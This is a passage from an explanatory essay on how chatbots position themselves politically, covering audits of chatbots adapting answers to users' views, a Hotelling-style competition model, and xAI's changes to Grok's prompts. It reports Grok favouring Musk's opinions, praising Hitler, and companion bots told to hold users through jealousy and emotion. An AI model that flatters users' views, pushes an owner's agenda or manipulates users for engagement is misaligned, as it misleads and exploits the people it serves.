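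Company policy could fill that gap. OpenAI instructs its models in its Model Spec not to have a political agenda, and Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness. Timoneda argues that developers weigh three risks: a direct answer can offend people, agreeing with everyone is inconsistent, and refusing is unhelpful. If so, chatbots should tend to agree with users when little is at stake. The audit tested this by also having users discuss whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems adapted their answers to the user's taste, including Gemma, which had refused every question about abortion.

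The chatbots could therefore mirror users' politics more than they do. Timoneda attributes this restraint to a choice by the developers, though some of it could be an unplanned result of training. Either way, a company that wanted its chatbot to agree with users more could probably achieve that with existing techniques.

MediaCat doubts that the present restraint will last, because AI companies face the same commercial incentives that shaped social media. It cites ChatGPT's "chatbaiting", or replies designed to keep the user chatting. None of these audits measured whether political agreement brings users back, so they cannot show how strong that incentive is. If agreement does bring users back, tuning for retention would weaken the moderating effect by moving m closer to 1.

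Users could easily miss such a change, because someone who gets a balanced answer cannot tell that the same chatbot gave another user a partisan one. Researchers would have to repeat these audits with each new version to detect it.

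## Grok: a competing chatbot with a public political identity

The influencer who gained followers by moving towards the extreme had to take them from rivals. Chatbots also compete for users, and the closest real counterpart to that influencer is Grok, which its developer, xAI, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, openly promote for its politics.

### Two chatbots with one position each

This calculation uses the same evenly spread population as the retention calculations, but with two chatbots, each of which has the same position for all its users. People still use a chatbot only if its position is within 0.2 of their own. Those within 0.2 of both use the nearer one, and split evenly if both are equally near.

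| Positions | First chatbot | Second chatbot | Use neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 0 and 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If both chatbots start at 0.5, they share the same 40 per cent of people, and either can gain users by moving away. No chatbot can have more than 40 per cent, so neither has a reason to move once both are between 0.2 and 0.8 and at least 0.4 apart. Moving below 0.2 or above 0.8 loses users, as it does for a single chatbot, so competition separates the two without sending them to the ends.

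How far apart the two chatbots settle depends on how tolerant people are. If people accept a chatbot up to 0.4 away from their own opinion, the two settle at 0.4 and 0.6. If people accept a distance of 0.5 or more, both move to the centre.

The American economist Harold Hotelling described this last case in *Stability in Competition* (1929). In his model, two sellers choose places on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Every customer buys from one of them, choosing whichever is cheaper including the cost of the trip. If prices are equal, a seller who moves towards the other keeps all the customers behind and wins some of those in between, so the two end up side by side. Hotelling thought this also explained why the Republican and Democratic parties were so alike.

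Later economists changed Hotelling's assumptions. In 1941 Arthur Smithies let customers buy less when they lived further away. A seller who moves inwards then loses sales near the end of the street, which can keep the two apart. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse corrected Hotelling's treatment of prices. In their example, the cost of a trip grows with the square of the distance, and the sellers go to opposite ends of the street to avoid a price war. Competition produces extremes here only because sellers can undercut each other, which matters less for chatbots that people use for free.

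A newcomer gains most when its rivals have left one side empty. Suppose three chatbots are at 0.4 and people again accept only positions within 0.2. A fourth would get 10 per cent of people if it joined them, 40 per cent at 0.8 and 20 per cent at 1. The real market looks a little like this, since the Financial Times audit found that Grok pulled users towards the centre-right while three of its rivals pulled them towards the centre-left. A company with no political views could therefore have chosen Grok's side to win users, so Grok's position alone is weak evidence of xAI's motives.

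### Which answers changed in 2025

According to Timoneda, an early audit found that Grok leaned left, and xAI then promised in 2023 to make it more politically neutral.

Most of the documented changes in 2025 came through the system prompt. In February an instruction led Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who made the change without approval. In May another unapproved change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then began publishing its prompts (Techyes, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*).

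According to PolitiFact, xAI officially changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Grok soon afterwards told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Grok also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness.

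To measure the effect of these instructions, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under the prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). The table gives two of the changes The Decoder describes. The example about Western civilisation comes from Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

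| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | No answer without "neutral statistics" (16 May) | The left, by number of incidents (after the 6 July prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |

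By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A few striking answers on their own would therefore exaggerate the overall shift to the right.

A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that in mid-2025 most of the rightward lean came from the prompt rather than the model's weights.

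However, the published prompts are an incomplete record. xAI partly blamed the antisemitic posts on an instruction to Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison could not find that instruction in any published prompt.

### Which answers changed in 2026

By March 2026 xAI was marketing Grok on its politics. A spokesperson called the new version, Grok 4.20, "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Musk posted screenshots in which four chatbots were asked whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude said yes, Grok said no, and Gemini called the question complex. Asked whether Trump had been right to order a strike on Iran, Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and the other two gave no definite answer.

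Grok's supporters chose these examples, so they are not a fair sample of any chatbot's answers. They also reward the kind of reply that xAI once discouraged. An earlier prompt, copied in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), allowed Grok to ignore the format if a political question forced one, and to look for a "non-partisan viewpoint".

Grok's rivals also show some political lean. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the models they tested usually answered survey questions more like Democrats than Republicans. But results depend heavily on what a test counts as bias. OpenAI told Miller that, by its own measure, fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show political bias.

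Timoneda's audit of July 2026, which found that Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with strongly liberal users on abortion, contains further signs that Grok takes the same position with different users. As users gradually revealed their views on abortion, only Grok, of the six systems, argued against strongly liberal ones. On Catalan independence, it leaned unionist with every group of users. But when users went on to ask about gun control, which they had not mentioned before, only Grok adapted its answers to the views they had expressed on abortion.

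Timoneda used xAI's developer interface, not the public chatbot on X. The conservative lean on abortion may therefore have come from training by then, although the Times had asked different questions in 2025.

xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, offers another measure. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats, this was true only about half the time. A uniform push to the right would have affected both parties. Instead, the apparent author became more conservative as the politician did, about twice as steeply as on Wikipedia.

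### Musk's views, a conservative audience or engagement

Musk's own views are the explanation for these changes with the most evidence. He complained about Grok's answer on Western civilisation and promised to "fix that by morning" before it changed. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, and its answer about violence changed the following month. Such quick changes leave little time to test whether they make users come back more often. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with Musk, also says he showed her messages in which he told engineers to make Grok more "based", a slang term of approval for someone who ignores political correctness.

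Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. When AFP asked it in July 2025 whether people should colonise Mars, it first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject and gave his opinion as its main answer. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company then told Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis" (The Decoder, 2025). If xAI's account is right, this behaviour was an unintended result of training, unlike the changes that Musk announced.

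Musk's political interests do not explain all of the bias, though. Koch and Posztos found no extra bias in the biographies of Republicans in races where America PAC, his campaign group, had spent money.

xAI plausibly wanted to win conservative users, and the advertising for Grok 4.20 fits that aim. Sherwood News, summarising reporting by the Times, writes that Musk wanted Grok to be "less woke and more popular". But there is no public evidence that xAI tested political answers on different groups of users or tracked whether conservatives stayed longer. The aim would also have moved Grok in the direction Musk already preferred, so the direction of the change doesn't show whether it came from that aim or from his own preferences.

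xAI certainly pursued engagement. According to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking with Grok. Instructions for Grok's AI companions told them to keep users' attention through emotion. One, a flirtatious anime character called Ani, was to demand "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and act jealous. Siddiqui and colleagues connect this push with companions and sexual material, and report no link between the measure and Grok's political answers.

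Grok's average daily downloads rose by 72 per cent in January 2026 compared with the same period in December. The rise coincided with a scandal over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, so it is poor evidence that Grok's politics attracted users.

Outsiders would need xAI's internal tests to separate the causes. If the company had compared two political prompts and kept the one that brought more people back, even when Musk disliked the answers, that would be strong evidence that retention was the cause. On the public evidence, Musk's preferences are the best-supported cause of the changes in 2025. The reason for the change on abortion between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 remains unknown.

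### Who uses which chatbot

In the calculation with three rivals at 0.4, the newcomer on the empty side gets three times as many users as each rival. Grok has no such lead. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of American adults, 44 per cent said they used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Claude (*Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 2026).

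Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026) reports that awareness of Grok rose by 7.5 percentage points between January and May 2026, while active use rose by only 1.5 points, to 9 per cent. People associated Grok, relative to other chatbots, most strongly with relieving boredom and casual chat.

The calculation also implies that conservatives will avoid chatbots if most chatbots lean left. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 49 per cent of Republicans and 50 per cent of Democrats used chatbots, including people who lean towards each party. Grok may hide a small gap by serving some Republicans who would otherwise not use a chatbot. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports a modest difference at work, where 27.8 per cent of Democrats and 22.5 per cent of Republicans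 used AI at least weekly in late 2025. This could reflect different jobs as well as different opinions.

The clearest sign of sorting by party comes from X, where people can publicly ask Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a claim. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined about 1.7 million such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true for Perplexity. Both bots were on X, so the overall party mix of its users cannot explain the difference.

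Slanted verdicts may not explain Grok's appeal to Republicans either. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok 3's verdicts on 188 posts matched those of a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. Grok's reputation may have drawn Republicans more than its answers did. However, these requests were public, and some people tag Grok only to mock the post's author. People who talk with Grok in private may differ.

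Most people may also have little reason to choose a chatbot by its politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by freesystems, reports that politics makes up about half a per cent of conversations with Claude in the United States, about as much as home furnishing. A user who mainly wants help with spreadsheets could accept a chatbot with opinions far outside the range they would tolerate in a commentator.

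Some smaller companies also offer chatbots with a declared political side. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, has one called Arya, and Trump's network Truth Social added an AI search tool in 2025. There is no sign that either has many users, but neither is among the seven chatbots for which Pew Research Center gives figures, so their use has not been directly measured. Even Grok's regular audience is small. When Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults in March which AI services they had used in the past week, 5 per cent named Grok and 31 per cent named ChatGPT.
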